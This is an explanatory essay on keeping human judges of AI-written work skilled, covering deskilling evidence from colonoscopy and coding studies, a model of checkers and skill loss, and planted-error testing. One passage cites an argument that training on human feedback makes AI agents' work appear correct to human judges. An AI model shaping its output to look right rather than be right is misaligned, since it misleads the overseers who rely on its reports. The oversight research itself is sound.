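Plain pairwise labels remain useful because they are quick and cheap to collect, and can pick up improvements too subtle for a rating scale or a rubric. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi acknowledge these advantages despite their negative result. A judge who needed two minutes to compare two programs and 20 minutes to write a correction could make ten comparisons in the time it takes to write one correction. When mistakes are random, the ten comparisons could easily be more useful.

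Preference labels also suit matters of taste. If a shop wants to know which of two greetings its customers find friendlier, the customers' preferences are the standard, and there may be no hidden fault to find. The customers might dislike both greetings, but a simple "both bad" option would let them say so.

When work has a standard other than the judge's taste, a developer can collect comparisons for most outputs and absolute verdicts for a sample. The sample has to cover every kind of assignment, because comparisons don't record the absolute level of quality, which can differ from one kind to the next. The judges who give these verdicts must know what to check.

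## Whether good choices can hide a loss of skill

A judge who knows what to check today may not know in two years, especially if an AI model writes all the code in the meantime. Companies would like early warning of this decline, and picks are the easiest part of a judge's work to monitor. How much warning the picks give depends on what the judge has lost and what the company compares them with.

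### Lost skill, missing skill and deference

Suppose three shop employees each approve refund function D, which ignores earlier refunds. A former programmer used to check for earlier refunds but stopped thinking to do so after two years of only picking between versions. A new recruit has only ever worked with AI-written code and never learned to check for them. A manager knows the rule but saw that an automated checker had passed D, and checked nothing else.

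People use "deskilling" both for losing a skill, as with the programmer, and for never acquiring it, as with the recruit. The manager still has the skill but defers to a tool, which psychologists call automation bias. According to Gan and Gan, experts are prone to it too, and training or instructions have not prevented it.

In the shop's records, the three approvals look identical. If the shop switched off the checker, the manager would probably look for earlier refunds again, but this would not help the other two. To tell the programmer from the recruit, the shop would need to know what each could do before. This matters because the programmer may need only a reminder, whereas the recruit has to learn how refunds work.

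### Recognition can outlast recall

Recognition helps a judge pick between candidate programs, and it can last far longer than the recall needed to write one. In *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces* (1975), Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger tested 392 high-school graduates, some of whom had left school nearly 50 years earlier. Even after about 35 years, people could pick out roughly 90 percent of their classmates' yearbook photographs from among those of strangers. They were much worse at listing their classmates' names from memory, and that ability faded sooner.

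Bahrick found something similar for school Spanish in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), which tested 733 people. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years after they stopped studying, then stayed roughly level for up to 30 years, even though most hardly used it. People who had learned more Spanish at school kept more of it. Recognition tests showed better retention than recall tests.

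Both studies compared different people at different times since leaving school, so neither measured how any individual's memory faded. The face recognition test was also easier than many judging tasks. Someone who knew a classmate can see that a stranger looks quite different, but two programs by the same AI model may differ by a single line.

Remembering faces and vocabulary also differs from practising a skill. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Reviewing code is cognitive and demands accuracy, so skill at it probably fades faster too.

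One could take the memory research as a warning. A programmer who stops writing code may still recognise the better of two functions for years after losing the ability to write either. Because the programmer's choices would stay good, the company would discover the loss only when it needed someone to write or repair a program.

One could also conclude that losing the ability to write code does little harm if overseers only have to recognise faults and can still do so. The employee who worked out 50 refunds by hand could show that D was faulty without ever having programmed.

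The right conclusion depends on how much of oversight requires recall. Noticing what D leaves out is more like listing classmates from memory than recognising their photographs, unless a written policy reminds the judge of the rule. But nobody can write down every fault in advance, and an overseer's own knowledge matters most for the faults that aren't listed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on pilots who rely on automation. These pilots largely keep their manual control skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An overseer needs those abilities more than manual control, so the skills that survive without practice are not always the ones oversight requires.

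### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken an expert's unaided skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The tool was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier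 examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that time trends, seasonal variation and other differences between patients could still explain it. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, as Margondai and colleagues note, so less effort or more time pressure could have contributed.

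Margondai and colleagues also object that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20 percent was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 21 percent relative drop in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination. A drop of a fifth would have been only about 0.01, and the margin of error was about 0.03, so the study could not have detected one.

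A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The margin of error allows for a small decline in these doctors, but hardly for one as large as the Polish estimate.

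Both results could be correct. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, and they mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the tool's marks might search less thoroughly on days without it, then search thoroughly again once it is gone for good. Searching less for this reason would be closer to the manager's deference than to forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

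The difference may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI tool, since it did not help them find more polyps even while it was on. The trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors can improve in that time for unrelated reasons.

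Some doctors think "deskilling" is the wrong description even if the Polish result is right. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may practise spotting growths less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Three of the original researchers replied that they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

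### Learning with an AI model at hand

The Polish and the experienced Norwegian doctors had learned their skill before AI tools arrived. Many future overseers will have had AI help from the start and may never acquire the skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

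According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the programmers with AI help averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. Yet everyone with AI help finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not. Someone who saw only the finished tasks would have thought the AI group had done slightly better. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

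The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense. Both groups read plenty of code, while the programmers without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone, which gave them practice at debugging.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug their code without trying to understand the result averaged between 24 and 39 percent, while those who asked about concepts or for explanations of the code averaged between 65 and 86 percent. The groups had only two to seven people each, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. Still, two people who had the assistant write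 their code and then asked about it got high scores, although their finished programs would have looked much like those of people who only pasted the code.

The quiz measured understanding, code reading and debugging, which are close to what an overseer needs. It did not test writing code or choosing the right approach, so it does not show whether the AI group had also become worse at either. Participants took it immediately after about half an hour of work, so it measured what they had learned but not what they would forget.

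*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce restrictions on AI, so someone who uses AI in place of practice can submit the same programs as someone who uses it alongside practice. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the competitions admitting people who combined AI with practice and excluding people who used it as a substitute. This evidence is observational and concerns producing solutions, so it does not show how well either group could check someone else's program.

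Medicine has the same gap in its evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, found that trainees and less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies how AI affects their later unaided performance as the priority question for future research. In Norway, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last figures were about equal. AI helped the doctors while they used it, but there was no clear sign that it had improved or reduced their unaided skill.

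People who work as checkers may also get less practice at producing. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers. They report that clients now generate routine work with AI and hire them to correct it, for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal argues that the hours a writer once spent developing writing skills now go to removing a model's mistakes. But the interviews did not test anyone's skills, and correcting drafts is practice at finding faults, so these freelancers could become worse writers while remaining good checkers.

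Research on older tools is a reason to be cautious about predicting that AI will erode people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while someone with an AI model can leave that decision to the model. This may make AI different, but the evidence is still limited. One reason, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that usage records show how people apply skills they already have far better than whether they are forming new ones, and controlled experiments that can measure learning are much smaller.

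### How a good record can hide a decline

If a judge becomes less skilled, the company may still see good results for several reasons. The simplest is that the generator has improved. Suppose a judge always chooses between two independent candidates, and both the generator and the judge change over two years.

| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Single candidate good | 60% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
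| Correct picks when only one candidate is good | 86% | 64% |
| Delivered outputs that are good | 77% | 84% |

The judge has lost most of their ability to tell good work from bad, but customers get better work than before because even a random pick would now be good 80 percent of the time. The judge's share of the available gain would fall from 71 to 28 percent, but no one would see this unless they also checked the rejected candidates. A fall in correct picks would not prove that the judge had become less skilled, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

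A company that compares judges only with one another can miss a shared decline. Suppose two judges compare a tidy but faulty function with an untidy one that works. Each notices the fault 70 percent of the time, independently, and otherwise picks the tidy function. They agree on 58 percent of pairs. After a few years without practice, each notices the fault only 10 percent of the time, and they agree on 82 percent of pairs. Their agreement has risen because they now usually make the same mistake. Ranking the judges would not help, since the best judge could stay at the top while everyone got worse.

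Many errors also surface late or never. A judge might review 1,000 outputs a year, 50 of them faulty. If the judge's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent of the faults, the number missed rises from 10 to 30. But if only one in ten of those comes to light within the year, the company will hear of about three instead of one. With an average of three, about 20 percent of years would still bring one or none by chance. Customers may be particularly slow to report faults that benefit them, such as refund function D's overpayments.

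An adenoma missed during a colonoscopy goes unnoticed on the day and may turn into cancer years later. Measuring detection directly, as the Polish researchers did, can reveal deskilling before those cancers appear. In such cases, the researcher Jacob Sherson is too pessimistic when he says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". But the Polish researchers assembled their data only after the six months were over and published the result more than three years later. A hospital that relied on news of missed cancers would have found out even later.

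Finally, an automated checker may be detecting the faults. If it removes most faulty candidates before the judge sees them, almost any pick will be good. If it flags faults for the judge, the judge can pick well just by reading the flags. In both cases, the record of good picks reflects the judge and the checker together, so it can improve even as the judge contributes less.

### A better checker and weaker people

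Gan and Gan have built a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, an organisation finds errors using people and an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. People lose some of their skill in every period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation chooses the level of skill that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

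The model uses the signal detection theory described earlier. If the evidence from people and the checker is independent, their squared sensitivities add up:

d′² = b + K + G

Here b is what people could detect without special training, K is what their skill adds, and G is what the checker adds. G drops to zero when the checker fails. In the illustration, b is 0.25 and the organisation wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work, so the share of errors it detects is Φ(d′ − 1.64).

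Gan and Gan calculated what the organisation would do with three different checkers. In each case the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | What it adds (G) | Skill the organisation keeps (K) | Errors detected while it works (%) | Errors detected when it first fails (%) | Errors detected ten periods later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
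| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| Most informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 71.5 |

All these figures come from the model, using values that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has observed such organisations or measured these detection rates.

The most informative checker leaves people with the least skill because it makes their skill seem hardly worth maintaining. Raising K from 0.48 to 5.12 would raise detection from 53 to 87 percent with the least informative checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with the most informative one. With the latter, the organisation therefore stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, but most errors get through in the meantime.

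The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because the better checker still reduces errors overall. In the long run, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the worst. During checker failures, though, it misses 41.3 percent with the best and 23.0 percent with the worst. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30 percent of the harm detects only 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

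By the earlier formula for choices, reviewers in this model would pick the good output from a mixed pair 97 percent of the time in the organisation with the worst checker and 99.8 percent in the one with the best, as long as the checker was working. Without it, the figures would be 95 and 73 percent. The loss of skill would therefore show only in picks made without the checker.

But this follows partly from the model's assumption that each person has a single sensitivity for both picking and checking. The refund judge's ranking did not depend on noticing earlier refunds, so even unaided picks may give less warning of lost skill in practice than in the model.

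The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools are more useful to experts because interpreting their reports takes knowledge, and a better version of such a tool could give an organisation more reason to train people. If skill hardly fades in a particular job, or if practice takes little time or money, the drop could be small. However, in the model, everyone knows when the checker has failed. If it failed unnoticed, nobody would start rebuilding the lost skill, and reviewers who had come to trust the checker might do worse than their own skill allowed.

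### Picking and checking in the same judges

To find out whether a loss of skill would in practice show in judges' choices, researchers would have to test the same judges repeatedly, both on picking the best output and on verifying work unaided. None of the studies of AI use described here did this.

| Study | Comparison | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before AI arrived and while they used it on other days | Finding adenomas unaided |
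| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before, during and after AI use | Finding polyps, with and without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two randomly assigned groups, tested once | Understanding, reading and debugging code unaided |
| Yao | Programmers' practice records and entry to competitions that ban AI | Solving programming problems |
| Rajpal | Freelancers' accounts of how their work had changed | None |

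*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) provides less evidence about loss of skill than it may seem to. It surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, during which the share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. Participants solved 95 percent of the easiest problems and 48 percent of the hardest, but this is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. They could use AI on every problem, and the study measured how confident they were that they could prove an answer correct, not whether they could. It also had no comparison group.

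The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, because they measured unaided detection in the same doctors more than once. If the Polish researchers had also shown those doctors pairs of recordings and asked which contained an adenoma, they could have seen whether the doctors got worse at choosing as well as at detecting. If doctors chose just as well while finding fewer adenomas on their own, a hospital that monitored only their choices would have missed the decline.

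## How to test whether a judge can oversee the work

A hospital has to switch the AI off and count the adenomas its doctors find to learn whether they can still detect them unaided. A company can test its overseers similarly, by giving them the tasks they are responsible for and comparing their results with known answers. Much of the test can use planted errors, which are faults someone adds to the work on purpose to see whether a judge finds them. The test for the shop's refund functions could have five parts.

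| Task | What the shop does | What a record of good picks leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject single outputs | Mixes functions that contain planted errors with sound ones | Where the judge draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable |
| Reject a whole set | Shows sets of four functions, some with no acceptable one | Whether the judge settles for the best of a bad set |
| Locate and explain a fault | Asks which line is wrong and which customers it affects | Whether the judge has the right reason |
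| Correct the fault | Describes a fault, asks for a repair and runs the result on hidden orders | Whether the judge can turn a diagnosis into sound work |
| Work without the usual aid | Switches off the automated checker for part of the test | How much of the record is due to the checker |

Judges should see the single functions before any sets, because seeing a version that subtracts earlier refunds would remind them of that rule. Some sets must contain an acceptable function, or a judge who rejects everything would get full marks. A rejection should count as finding the planted error only if the judge names the error, since a judge who rejects D for its untidy layout has not noticed that it overpays customers.

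A judge's scores for picking the better output and for catching single errors can differ widely. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with a wrong rating than with a correct one 77 percent of the time, so they would have picked the correct rating from a pair that often if they had chosen the one they agreed with more. But they detected only 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors.

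Apartsin and Aperstein point out that nobody can correct a flaw they have not detected, so the shop should describe the fault before asking for a repair. They suggest that if judges make corrections by instructing the model, the instruction should be graded on whether it addresses the most serious flaw first, is specific, and improves the output. Everyday use may provide little evidence of skill at detecting or correcting flaws. In one study they cite, which covered 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT, students explicitly verified the output in about 4 percent of exchanges and made corrective edits in about 2.5 percent.

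### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the shop's judges find 75 percent of planted errors this year, and the shop wants to know if that falls to 60 percent. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there is none to 5 percent, counting both rises and falls. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.75 and 0.60, n is about 150.

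With 50 errors in each period, the shop would have just over a one in three chance of detecting the same fall. Detecting a fall from 75 to 70 percent would take about 1,250 errors per period. If ten judges shared 150 errors, the shop could tell whether the group had got worse, but 15 errors each would be too few to tell which judges had. The two sets of errors must also be equally hard to find, so the shop could prepare 300 at the start and randomly assign half to each period.

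Judges may also find fewer errors only because they have become more lenient, so the shop has to measure how often they reject sound work too.

| Judges | Planted errors found (%) | Sound outputs rejected (%) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 75 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Later, less skilled | 60 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Later, equally skilled but more lenient | 60 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Later, less skilled but stricter | 75 | 11 | 1.9 |

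A shop that counted only errors found would wrongly suspect a loss of skill in the third row and miss one in the fourth.

Telling these cases apart takes a much larger test. To detect the fall in sensitivity from 2.3 to 1.9 with the same power, the shop would need about 300 planted errors and 800 sound outputs in each period. It needs so many sound outputs because judges rarely reject them, which makes the rejection rate hard to estimate precisely.

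Some tests of AI judges count the errors a judge finds but not the false errors it reports. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems this way on research papers with 100 planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for an AI tool that checks papers. People confirmed 83.2 percent of the mistakes the tool reported, but it found only 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes.

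### Separating people from their tools

Gan and Gan, whose model showed how a better checker could leave people less skilled, also propose a way to measure this effect in a real organisation. The first step is to specify the kind of error people must catch and what information they would still have if the checker failed. The next is to test them with and without the checker, on new cases whose correct answers are known.

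Squared sensitivities add up in their model, so subtraction separates the reviewers' contribution from the checker's. In their illustration, the reviewers catch 50 percent of errors alone, a sensitivity (d′) of 1.645, and 91.1 percent with the intermediate checker, a d′ of 2.993. Squaring these gives 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. To catch 90 percent alone without rejecting any more of the sound work, the reviewers would need a squared sensitivity of 8.56, about three times their current 2.71.

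The organisation would also run the checker alone on the same cases. If people using the checker do worse than the sum of the two separate results predicts, they may be deferring to it, or both may rely on the same evidence. Repeating the checker-only test on current work could reveal that the checker has become less reliable.

Retests would then show how quickly people's skill fades, provided the organisation records how much they practised in between. The organisation also needs to know how long training takes. If people lose 10 percent of their capability each period and new training first helps in the fourth period after the checker fails, they must start with at least 1.37 times the required capability to avoid falling short before then.

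Gan and Gan describe these assessment questions as proposals, not a validated standard. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25, so it can reveal a large shortfall but not a small yearly decline. Tests with planted errors also measure only how well the judge detects the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

### Planted errors in airports and hospitals

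Many airports already plant errors in ordinary work. A computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's belongings, and the screener gets feedback on whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

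Screeners at the airport studied caught 88 percent of the planted threat images. But screeners who rated a sample of these images judged that 34 percent contained visible artefacts or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays and only 8 percent of those of bags. A screener who learned to recognise badly inserted pictures could score well without being good at finding real weapons.

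Faults are also usually much rarer in real work than in a test, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

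The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a similar pattern in a laboratory study. People missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16 percent when they appeared 10 percent of the time and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets also look at fewer objects. They raise fewer false alarms too, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

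A company that tests its judges on a set of outputs where half contain errors will probably overestimate how many errors they catch at work. But planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. At one planted error per 50 outputs, a test with 150 errors needs 7,500 outputs, which would take ten judges about 38 working days if each read 20 a day.

The company could instead plant errors often to keep judges alert. This may change how readily they report errors more than how well they tell errors from correct work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. People found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and they got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

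Evidence from people who oversee AI-written code is more limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Planted errors may also differ from those an AI model makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback makes their work appear correct to human judges. If so, faults invented by a colleague could be too easy to find. It would be better to plant the generator's own faulty outputs, saved when their faults are discovered. Evans and colleagues did something similar by including cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. A test built this way would still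 leave out the kinds of fault that nobody has ever found.

### Practice as a safeguard

A test reveals a decline in skill only after it has begun, so some industries also require regular practice. In the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot who hasn't must make them under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

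There is some evidence that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted skill at a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But the study was observational and does not show how much practice is enough. An overseer could also meet a quota of reviews by approving everything without thinking. Gan and Gan therefore suggest basing the minimum amount of unaided checking on how many errors people need to detect, rather than on hours, and combining it with regular tests.

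Simulation can replace some of this practice. Pilots may do all three take-offs and landings in an approved simulator. Reactor operators must work real shifts and pass an annual operating test, which may use a simulator. Simulation is especially useful for rare events, since an operator could work for years without seeing a serious accident. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies found that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to keep detecting threats well.

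Simulation seems well suited to code review, because reading an old program with a known fault is almost the same task as reading a new one. It is less suitable when much of the difficulty is working out what the program should do. A judge who occasionally writes a refund function from the policy has to work out what the policy requires, and may find a rule that no test covers. Occasionally writing code is probably most useful for judges of this kind of work, but there is little direct evidence on how much they would need to write to keep their ability to check it.

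### Answering before judging

Judges can also get some of this practice by writing their own answer before they look at the AI model's. Doing so makes them recall the requirements without cues, and may prevent a polished output from shaping their idea of what a good one looks like. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept AI advice, for example by having them decide before they see it, can reduce overreliance. That experiment was about advice on decisions, so it does not show whether writing an answer first helps people find faults in a long program or report.

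The method could backfire if the judge's own answer is wrong, as it did for weaker AI judges. It also removes much of the benefit of using AI if the judge has to do the whole job first. The judge could save effort by writing down only what a good output must do. The shop's judge could work through the policy and calculate the correct refund for five awkward orders before opening the candidates. The shop could test whether this preparation helps by randomly choosing which planted errors judges see after doing it.

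### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The shop's coding model would probably fall outside them. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

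The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article specifies a test of competence, a minimum detection rate or an amount of practice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people with authority would notice a fault.

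These rules do not apply yet. The EU published amendments to the Act in July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the two above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) updated that month.

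### Costs and the case for testing teams

If checking an output takes ten minutes, checking 150 outputs with planted errors takes judges 25 hours in each period. Somebody also has to create the errors and confirm that the supposedly sound outputs have none. The company must also stop planted errors from reaching customers. In the mammography study, the researchers kept the inserted cases out of official records.

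Keeping people ready to work unaided costs money too. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring people to catch at least half of all errors during any checker failure raised the organisation's costs by about 15 percent with the best checker, and not at all with the other two. A company that can safely pause the work or use a second checker may not need to keep people ready in this way. The full test therefore makes most sense where a missed fault could do serious harm and work has to continue.

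One could also object that no single person needs to pass every part. One person might find faults, another might repair them, and a tool might run the tests. Goldfarb and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. Most of the experts who applied their standards for AI answers about the news had not helped develop those standards, and an AI judge reproduced the experts' verdicts on sources with F1 scores of 81 and 97 out of 100.

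*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of a US food-assistance programme, also supports combining methods. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. The AI could not detect some other kinds of error even in principle.

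As with AI judges, combining people works best when they miss different errors. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors independently, and either can reject an output, together they catch 84 percent. If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 60 percent. Independent reviewers who each reject 5 percent of sound work will together reject almost 10 percent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but did not reduce missed targets when only 10 percent of images contained one.

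The objection is therefore a good reason to test the team as a whole as well as its members. The shop could plant errors at the start of its normal process and count how many reach the end, then repeat the test with one person or tool missing. Suppose one employee tests each function against a checklist, another reads the code for technical faults, and a manager approves the function if both are satisfied. If the checklist omits earlier refunds, all three could do their own jobs correctly and still release function D.
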